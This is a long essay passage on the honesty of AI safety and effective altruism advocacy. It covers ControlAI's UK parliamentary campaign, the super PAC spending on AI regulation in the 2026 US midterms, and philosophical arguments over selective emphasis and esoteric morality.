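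*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives a fuller account of the British campaign. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters went on to sign. Email campaigns seem to have mattered much less. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatories.

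lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed. It gained about 94 signatories a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 in about a year, but all of them were MPs. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Counting only MPs, it gained about 35 a year. That is still impressive for about three staff working on an unfamiliar subject, though it isn't a record, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

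### What British lawmakers put their names to

The statement that the 125 parliamentarians signed is milder than ControlAI's mission. The signatories begin by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

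A lawmaker could sign this statement without wanting a ban on superintelligence, or even believing that extinction is likely, because it mentions extinction only to report what other people have said. ControlAI accurately describes its coalition as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The Torchbearer post describes them as recognising the risk of extinction, which goes slightly beyond the text they signed.

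The campaign discloses its aim, telling lawmakers about extinction in the briefing and stating its mission on its website. Like the nuclear freeze, the regulation is a first step that people can support for its own sake. Some signatories have gone further than the text they signed. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, called for an international prohibition on superintelligence, a technology he said "could extinguish humanity" (Browne 2026).

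In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

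| Who | What they wanted most, as far as the record shows | What they said or signed publicly | What the amendment offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | To prevent superintelligence and so avert extinction | That aim, on its website. It asked lawmakers for binding regulation | An emergency power and official attention to superintelligence, but no ban |
| Alex Sobel (Labour) | Probably close to ControlAI's aim, since he also introduced its bill against superintelligence | Support for the campaign | The same |
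| John McDonnell (Labour) and Sir Desmond Swayne (Conservative) | Unclear beyond the campaign statement | They signed the statement | One kind of binding rule for powerful AI |
| The other co-sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru | Unclear | Support for the amendment | A power to deal with threats to security and infrastructure |

The text only partly served ControlAI's priority. It would have given Britain something like the off-switch that MIRI asks for, but a company could have kept developing superintelligence until an emergency arose. Such a switch may be useful if dangerous systems give some warning, but it would be nearly useless if humanity did not survive the first emergency. An MP who cared only about protecting hospitals from a rogue AI system would have got much more of what she wanted.

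The House of Commons hadn't considered the amendment by early May 2026. ControlAI also drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, whose title names the internal priority. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

The government is harder to reach than backbenchers. Ministers' published diaries from late 2024 to the end of 2025 record at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect because ControlAI concentrated on Parliament, although it also briefed the prime minister's office. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat 125 signatures as a measure of influence over what the government does.

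### Beginning with jobs and children

Other campaigners think that most people will never organise around extinction and that waiting for them wastes time. Messages about jobs and children did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation and that campaigners should start with everyday harms instead.

Some organisations already work this way. The Alliance for Secure AI keeps a tracker of American job losses that employers or others have attributed to AI. The count had passed 110,000 when AI Directory summarised a report on the tracker. Someone who has just lost an office job can see why the tracker matters without a theory of superintelligence, but she can't tell from the number alone whether the organisation worries more about layoffs or about losing control of AI.

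Engagious published an unusually frank explanation of why the order of messages matters. Before testing its script on focus groups, the firm hypothesised that campaigners should start with people's current concerns, "then harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks", and finish with regulation. Critics of staged disclosure could cite this plan. A campaign would be following the same plan much less openly if it advertised the message about children and saved the message about catastrophe for people who joined.

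The script ends with six proposals: government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Only the last directly addresses one of the everyday complaints that open the script, though testing or state laws could cover some of the others. A mother who supports the package because a chatbot upset her son may therefore get measures that do not address her complaint, such as a kill switch for a system he will never use.

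It seems better to judge a campaign by whether its remedy helps with the harm that won people's support than by whether the campaigners mentioned extinction. A petition for cage-free eggs meets this test, and so would a law that makes companies test chatbots on children before release, whatever its authors feared most. A law that only restricts chip exports would fail the test if campaigners had promoted it as protection for children.

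Some campaigners who talk about children are concerned with children's safety, not extinction. Common Sense Media was advising parents about films, games and websites long before ChatGPT existed. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that by late 2025 the organization was promoting a California ballot measure on AI and child safety. If an AI safety group joins such a campaign, the coalition has at least two sincere motives, and the AI safety group may well share the concern for children. A critic would need to show what the group told its own funders before concluding that children were a pretext.

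Much of the argument between the two strategies is about how large a change the world needs. If only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction, as MIRI believes, a law on chatbots and children is worth very little, and support from people who have never thought about extinction will disappear when the halt requires them to give something up. If testing and incident reports would remove much of the danger, it matters much less why people voted for them. Someone could therefore accept all of Trippenbach and colleagues' findings about messages and still side with MIRI.

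The laws that exist so far are closer to the moderate position. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports by the day they release a model. New York's RAISE Act requires them to disclose how they manage safety and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and neither law requires them to stop development.

### What voters saw in 2026

The gap between purpose and message was widest in the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 2026, and the AI industry was responsible for much of it. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favors light regulation, and Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and push for stronger safeguards.

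| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and strong federal regulation |
| Major donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
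| Subjects of some early advertisements | Democrats' past achievements, such as voting for the Affordable Care Act, in Illinois; a spot for the Republican Chris Gober in Texas that left out AI | Children's online safety in Tennessee; keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries in Nebraska |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

Published totals for AI-related political money differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few leading donors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the election. That total includes unspent money, and gifts from both Anthropic and its opponents. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put AI super PACs' spending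 at $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that both sides also spent heavily on state elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. Some of that money is also in the tracker's total, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

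When both networks started advertising in the first primaries, NBC News found that their advertisements didn't mention AI. Their subjects included immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) named American Mission, part of Leading the Future's network, as the biggest AI-related spender in Texas by mid-March. Its advertisement for Gober was among those that didn't mention AI.

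A voter in Illinois might see an advertisement from Leading the Future praising a candidate's record on health care. The claim may be true, like the one in Northfield Giving's leaflet, but Northfield at least spent some of its money on nets. If the voter cares about health care and backs the candidate because of the advertisement, she helps an organisation that doesn't exist to improve health care and has no plans to work on it.

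The omission makes sense if the spending is also aimed at politicians. Molly White, who runs the tracker, told NPR that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A politician who sees a colleague lose after an $8 million campaign can work out who paid and why, even if the advertisements were about something else. Some donors on the other side were also thinking about politicians. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he feared that "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence.

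Public First's advertisements were somewhat closer to its purpose. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes one supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and an AI bill of hers, and another backing Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. People who worry about losing control of AI often favor restricting chips. Children's online safety is less closely related to AI safety, though both involve regulating technology companies.

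Blackburn's AI bill also shows how the phrase "national framework" can serve opposite aims. The bill would write into law President Trump's call for a national framework, which he made in an order against state AI laws. Leading the Future also wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. A voter who hears that a candidate supports a national framework can't tell whether the candidate wants strict rules or hardly any.

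In some cases the networks obscured who was speaking as well as why. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

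The safety side did something similar. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cites a report that Public First secretly backed a Colorado Democrat through a PAC focused on Latino voters. This is harder to defend than an advertisement about children, because viewers who know that an AI safety group paid for an advertisement can at least guess at its motives, while those who think it comes from a Latino organisation have no reason to connect it with AI.

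Anthropic's money is also difficult to trace. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions to the non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. Even if the condition was sincere, a restricted gift can pay for an organisation's other work and leave more of its unrestricted money for campaigning.

### Who can take credit for the results

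The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending from the two networks. Fortune (2026) counted $27 million, including $19 million from a wider set of groups that supported Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sides that he wouldn't take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment".

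Leading the Future could say it had beaten the candidate it opposed, and safety advocates could say the seat had gone to someone who agreed with them. Bores thought the spending had helped raise AI as an issue. The result is weak evidence of whether talking about AI wins votes, because voters who supported regulation could choose either man.

Win rates are not much more informative, because both networks could raise theirs by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the largest of those races, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South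 Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

By then many candidates were talking about technology without AI safety groups having to pay for it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or state governor in which campaigns had paid for messages about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were data centres, the cost of living and corruption, though some candidates also talked about children or the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it had reason to present this as a winning message, but candidates don't usually spend money on subjects that do badly in their own polling.

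On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People mostly oppose data centres near their homes because of the environment and their quality of life, and many would have done so even if nobody had worried about extinction. The votes are therefore weak evidence that the strategy of starting with everyday harms works. They also may not serve the AI safety movement's main aim. If a company builds in the next state instead, the residents get what they wanted, but the AI is just as powerful.

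*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although the Center would benefit from a story about voters punishing the industry. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Democrats also did well generally, so groups that mostly backed Democrats would have done well whatever their advertisements were about.

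Events outside the campaigns probably mattered too. In September, members of Congress were working on AI proposals amid growing concern that developers might lose control of their models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the concern to recent cyber incidents. A blunt book about extinction and a tracker of lost jobs didn't cause those incidents, but both may have affected how politicians understood them.

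Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, an AI safety group funded by technology workers. She told Curi before the election that it would test whether candidates who took the industry's money and opposed real regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood this as a central reason for their defeat. The second test gives campaigners on both sides a reason to claim more credit than the evidence supports, because politicians voting on the next AI bill will respond to what they believe happened in South Carolina.

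## Arguments over whether selective emphasis is honest

A student who opens a talk with malaria nets and a campaigner who opens with children's safety can both avoid saying anything false. Whether they are being honest depends on what they owe their audience beyond true statements, and people who share the same fears about AI disagree about that.

### The case for leaving things out

Speakers have limited time and always leave out some of what they believe. If omitting an important belief were enough to make a speaker dishonest, every speaker would be dishonest, so critics of selective emphasis have to explain which omissions are wrong.

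Some conclusions also sound absurd without the steps that lead to them. Yudkowsky calls this problem inferential distance, meaning the gap between what an audience already believes and what a speaker wants to explain. In a 2007 passage that Gleiberman quotes, he wrote that a clear argument has to cover the whole gap, "starting from what the audience already knows or accepts". A speaker who skips steps will seem crazy. For example, someone who tells strangers that software might kill them has skipped the arguments that AI could become more capable than people, that it could pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and that nobody might be able to switch it off.

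A listener can also accept the early steps of the argument and stop there. In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a critic who dislikes donations to "weird sci-fi charities", and asks whether the critic gives 10% of their income to normal ones. The case for giving generously to good charities doesn't depend on any claim about AI, so a speaker who argues only for that has made a complete argument. This is a good defence if the speaker is happy for people to stop there, but a weaker one if she regards those who do as unfinished, as some of the leaders Gleiberman quotes seem to have done.

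People often support the same political measure for different reasons. A doctor who treats asthma and a parent who wants a quieter street can campaign together for a bypass without either deceiving the other.

The last argument is about the stakes. Sarah Constantin, a blogger, had accused effective altruists of tolerating dishonesty. Her *Response to Criticism* (2017) reports that Holly Elmore, a member of the movement, asked her to suppose that less respectful persuasion brought in more life-saving donations, and then asked, "How many lives is extra respect worth?" If a franker talk loses two donors who would each have paid for enough nets to save a child, two children die. If the cause is preventing human extinction, the possible loss is far greater.

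Constantin had already answered this reasoning in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, the post that started the argument. She pointed out that it could equally defend a movement that helped nobody but claimed to. She compared the result to a financial bubble, in which investors look at the share price and never at the company. People who exaggerate for a good cause persuade others, who exaggerate in turn, and nobody checks whether the cause is still good. Effective altruists need outsiders who know enough to tell them they are wrong, and this need grows as more depends on being right about AI.

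### What the listener loses

Constantin also objects that selective emphasis can violate consent. She thinks that giving to charity is a personal choice, whereas respecting other people's consent is an obligation, so a speaker can't make up for violating it by saving more lives. Elmore thought Constantin was too fixated on "meticulously informed consent". Informed consent is a term from medicine, where a patient should know the important facts before agreeing to an operation. Going to a second meeting about charity is much less serious than surgery, but a newcomer who came to hear about malaria hasn't agreed to let the organisers try to change her career.

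Sam Hilton, who had organised effective altruist groups, said in 2020 that he had met people who suspected that organisers offering help with doing good "knew all along and were just pretending to be open to your thing". Giving each cause equal time wouldn't answer this complaint, because it is about organisers hiding a conclusion they had already reached.

Gleiberman thinks the idea of inferential distance can mislead people. Speakers can use it to build what Gleiberman calls a "credibility bridge", in which each claim seems plausible because of the one before it and the vocabulary never changes. A listener might start by agreeing that "it's good to help others" and end up working in banking to fund personal assistants for AI researchers, so that humanity can colonise the galaxy. Gleiberman calls this indoctrination, which seems too strong, since a geometry proof also leads people step by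 step to a surprising conclusion.

The steps of a proof are certain, but those of an argument about AI usually aren't. Suppose such an argument has five steps, each 80% likely to be true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is only about 33%, so a listener who accepts each step as settled will end up much too confident in the conclusion. If the speaker states the conclusion at the start, the listener has more reason to examine each step, and the speaker can still explain all five. Inferential distance is therefore a poor reason to hide the conclusion, even though it is a good reason to explain slowly.

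Broad words cause a different problem, because they let speakers decide afterwards what they promised. Constantin's example is the Giving What We Can pledge, which the organisation's website described as "a promise, or oath". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued that people should use "the interpretation of the pledge that produces the best outcome". He compared the pledge to a marriage vow, which people make sincerely but sometimes abandon when the marriage becomes too harmful. Wiblin was at least open about his view, and he thought a looser reading would let more people take part. But if results determine what a promise meant, the people who relied on it can't hold anyone to it. Donors face the same problem when a leader asks for money to "do good" and later says that this always included AI.

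Listeners may also stop trusting a speaker when they learn what was left out. In 2014, an Oxford undergraduate who cared mostly about art went to an event about how artists could improve the world. It turned out to be an 80,000 Hours event, where an art dealer encouraged people to give away much of their income. The student didn't accuse anyone of making a false statement but avoided the movement for about three years. This is one person's account, given later from memory and without the flyer.

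### Moralities that might have to be secret

Some philosophers have defended secrecy, which goes further than selective emphasis. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, believed that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he considered a person who could do more good by breaking a useful moral rule. If she breaks it openly, other people may copy her in situations where breaking it does harm, so the act might be right only if she keeps it secret. Sidgwick concluded that it could be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate in public. He added that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

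The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to a morality in which a small elite knows the real principles and everyone else follows simpler ones. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

Philosophers call a morality esoteric if its own principles give people reason not to teach it openly. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that if consequences determine what is right, the consequences of telling people must also count. They thought most people's dislike of secrecy was useful, because secrecy is usually dangerous, but that this dislike didn't prove secrecy is always wrong.

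Singer's own advice about giving is a milder case. His drowning child argument seems to require comfortable people to give away a great deal, but in *The Life You Can Save* (2009) he recommended a public standard that starts at about 5% of income for most of them, because asking for more might raise less. He explained this in the book, so readers could learn both what he asked of them and what he thought morality demanded.

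Immanuel Kant held nearly the opposite view to Sidgwick's. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed hidden. A ruler who plans to break treaties whenever it suits him can't announce this, because nobody would then sign a treaty with him. Kant didn't think openness was enough to make an action right, since a ruler with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide his plans.

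In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls similarly required that the principles governing a society be ones that all its citizens can know and accept. He applied this requirement to a society's main institutions, not to campaign messages, but a later essay is closer to the AI campaigns. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) allows people to argue from beliefs they don't share, as long as they say that they don't share them. A campaigner who worries only about extinction could therefore tell a union how AI threatens its members' jobs, if she admitted that jobs weren't her own reason.

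Publicity in this sense applies to a policy rather than to every fact. The police can keep the position of an unmarked car secret while telling everyone that they use unmarked cars. Few people would mind if a student group printed on its syllabus, "We start with poverty because the argument about AI takes longer to explain." But the group could hardly print, "We leave AI until week six because you'll have made friends by then and be less likely to leave." The order of the course is the same in both cases, but only the second reason would undermine the plan if it were made public.

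Jeff Sebo's *Esoteric Altruism* (2023) is about whether effective altruism needs Sidgwick's kind of secrecy. Sebo starts from the worry that trying to do the most good might be a bad way of doing it. Utilitarians can reply that their theory may be true even if nobody should believe it, but effective altruists can't easily say the same. On Sebo's account, effective altruism is a practical project, and a project fails if people shouldn't carry it out.

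Sebo distinguishes three ways in which effective altruism could be esoteric. It might require such indirect reasoning that the original aim almost disappears from people's daily work, as if an astronomy club called itself a string theory club because string theory underlies astronomy. It might require people to deceive others, if most of those who heard its ideas would apply them badly. Or it might require people to deceive themselves, since someone who sees her family mainly as a means of doing good may be a poor parent. Sebo thinks effective altruism involves a moderate amount of all three, and he does not find this particularly problematic. He doubts the extreme version, because it would require a method of weighing harms and benefits that was reliable enough to prove itself unreliable for everything else.

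Sebo's case for "moderate deception" offers limited support to people who lead with malaria nets. One of his examples is keeping quiet about information that someone could use to make a weapon, which doesn't mislead anyone about what a group wants. Another is promoting longtermism only when there is time to explain its limits, such as respect for people's rights. That is close to staged disclosure, but his concern is that people might use longtermism to justify harming others. He doesn't defend leaving AI out because it would put people off, which is a worry about an unpopular idea rather than a dangerous one. He also warns that systematic deception is hard to maintain, risks exposure and makes it harder for a movement to grow.

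### Insiders who wanted more candour

Ozy Brennan objected in 2017 that spin would defeat the purpose of effective altruism. Brennan's typical example was Feeding America, a large charity that said one in eight Americans struggled with hunger. The underlying figure was for households, including some that worried about running out of food and couldn't always afford balanced meals. Any single charity can excuse a distortion like this because the money will do good, but when they all do it, donors can't tell which charities are best, which is the problem effective altruists were supposed to solve.

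Brennan therefore wanted people who spoke as effective altruists to name the cause they thought best, even if it put listeners off. Brennan also wanted introductory material to use examples from the writer's own preferred cause, or equal numbers of examples on poverty, animals and existential risk. Brennan had no objection to smart clothes or sad photographs, or to effective altruists at ordinary charities continuing to advertise as those charities always had.

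One reader who had shifted focus from poverty to AI replied with a compromise, which was to introduce effective altruism by comparing guide dogs with treatment for blindness and to give honest opinions about AI if anyone asked. Another reader distinguished simplifications that pupils can build on, such as a physics teacher's surface without friction, from those they must later unlearn, such as the claim that a rolling ball stops because stopping is natural. By that standard, poverty is a fair example of how charities differ, but "effective altruism is about poverty" isn't a fair description of the movement.

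Constantin made a related distinction between cooperative and exploitative communication. A salon that advertises to people with curly hair gives them useful information, whereas a website with a large "buy" button and a tiny "no thanks" button is designed to profit from visitors' carelessness. She found most discussion among effective altruists cooperative, but feared that the movement's organisations were starting to target people who wouldn't ask awkward questions.

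Constantin's evidence was a handful of online comments that she and her friends had noticed because they seemed unusually bad. After criticism, she withdrew much of what she had said about Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had urged people to contact organisations before criticising them in public. Todd told her that the organisation's career guide "says what we think", including about AI, even where this could make the organisation look bad. She also accepted that none of the remarks she had quoted was a lie. She still thought that egregious examples were a fair reason to suspect a wider problem, and noted that some of her critics had defended dishonesty for the greater good. Raymond Arnold, in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with her main points but thought that her post lacked the cooperative spirit she recommended. The comments she quoted were mostly about criticism,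 pledges and evidence, so they are weak evidence of how often people hid an interest in AI.

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused the AI safety movement itself of dishonesty. Their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* criticised people who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly supported something milder. This habit can mislead colleagues as well as the public. If 60 of 100 researchers want a halt and only five say so, each of the other 55 may think that hardly anyone agrees with them.

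According to a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, some readers objected that a lie of omission isn't a lie. One pointed out that witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if leaving things out counted as lying. This is a reasonable point about the word "lie", but courts added the phrase because a witness can mislead a jury without saying anything false. The objection doesn't settle when someone outside a courtroom is entitled to the whole truth.

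Nate Soares argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that more people should "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". He argued mainly on practical grounds that listeners pick up on social cues, so they are more likely to dismiss a speaker who seems ashamed of her fears than one who treats them as sensible. If he is right, campaigners seldom have to choose between honesty and influence.

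Some of the discussion under the forum version, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, was about what courage requires. One commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when it wasn't obvious to the audience. Another thought the best examples of candour left listeners free to disagree, unlike phrases such as "we can all agree". Candour also wouldn't give the movement a single message, because a researcher who openly puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will sound much milder than Soares even though both are being candid.

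### Four questions about a message

These arguments suggest four questions for judging a particular message:

1. Would the listener object to having acted on it if she learned the rest?
2. Can she easily find the speaker's fuller aim?
3. Does the speaker answer truthfully when asked?
4. Does the listener give money or years of work because of it?

A speaker who gives a false answer to a direct question has lied, whatever the answers to the other three questions. The first question, whether listeners would object if they knew what was left out, is harder because speakers tend to assume a favorable reaction. The reason for the omission helps answer it. If a speaker came to talk about malaria and had only ten minutes, her listeners may not mind that she skipped AI. If she skipped it because she thought they would walk out, she already expects them to object.

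The fourth question affects how much the speaker has to disclose without being asked. A listener giving up an hour can reasonably look at a website if she wants to know more, but one about to change her degree should hear the important facts from the speaker before she decides.

Suppose Anna gives all her donations to AI research. She tells 40 students, accurately, how well malaria nets work and asks each of them for £10 a month. The money buys nets, and the evidence for nets doesn't depend on where Anna gives. Some students may still wonder why she doesn't follow her own advice, so she must explain if they ask. She passes the test as long as she doesn't call nets the best use of their money, which she doesn't believe. She could say instead, "I give to AI research, but if you want to help people alive today, I think this is one of the best ways." If the talk is also meant to recruit students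 to a group that will encourage them to work on AI, she should tell them that too, because they may end up giving years of work rather than £10 a month.

Suppose a group that fears extinction from AI joins several parents' organisations behind a bill that would make companies check chatbots for risks to children before release. A mother who signs a petition for the bill spends a minute on it and gets the protection she wanted. She probably wouldn't object to the group's other fears, particularly if its website states them. The parents' organisations rely on the group much more, because their staff may spend two years on the bill, so they need to know what the group would give up in a negotiation. If legislators offered to drop the checks for children in return for stricter rules on the most powerful models, the group might be tempted to accept. Its partners would have good reason to object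 if they learned this only when the offer came, so the group should tell them its priorities before they start.

A young biologist tells a careers adviser that she hopes to work on malaria and asks how she can do the most good. The adviser thinks she should work on AI but expects her to dislike the idea, so he recommends a two-year course in machine learning as "useful in almost any field". This may be true, but she would reasonably object if she discovered his real reason halfway through the course. She came for his judgement and is about to spend two years following it, so he should tell her what he thinks without waiting for her to ask, even if his website already ranks AI first.

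Todd claims that the 80,000 Hours career guide says what the organisation thinks. If so, the guide would meet this standard for its readers, but people who hear only an interview may learn less. In 2022, a forum member complained that Todd had not mentioned AI when he appeared on a BBC programme about the best job for doing good.

Advisers can also mislead people about risks. The same member noticed that 80,000 Hours warned on its philosophy careers page that academic jobs were extremely hard to get. On its page about global priorities research, a field it was keen for people to enter, it recommended a doctorate in economics or, failing that, philosophy, but according to the member it left out the warning. Someone who read only the second page could spend seven years on a philosophy doctorate before finding out how few jobs there were.
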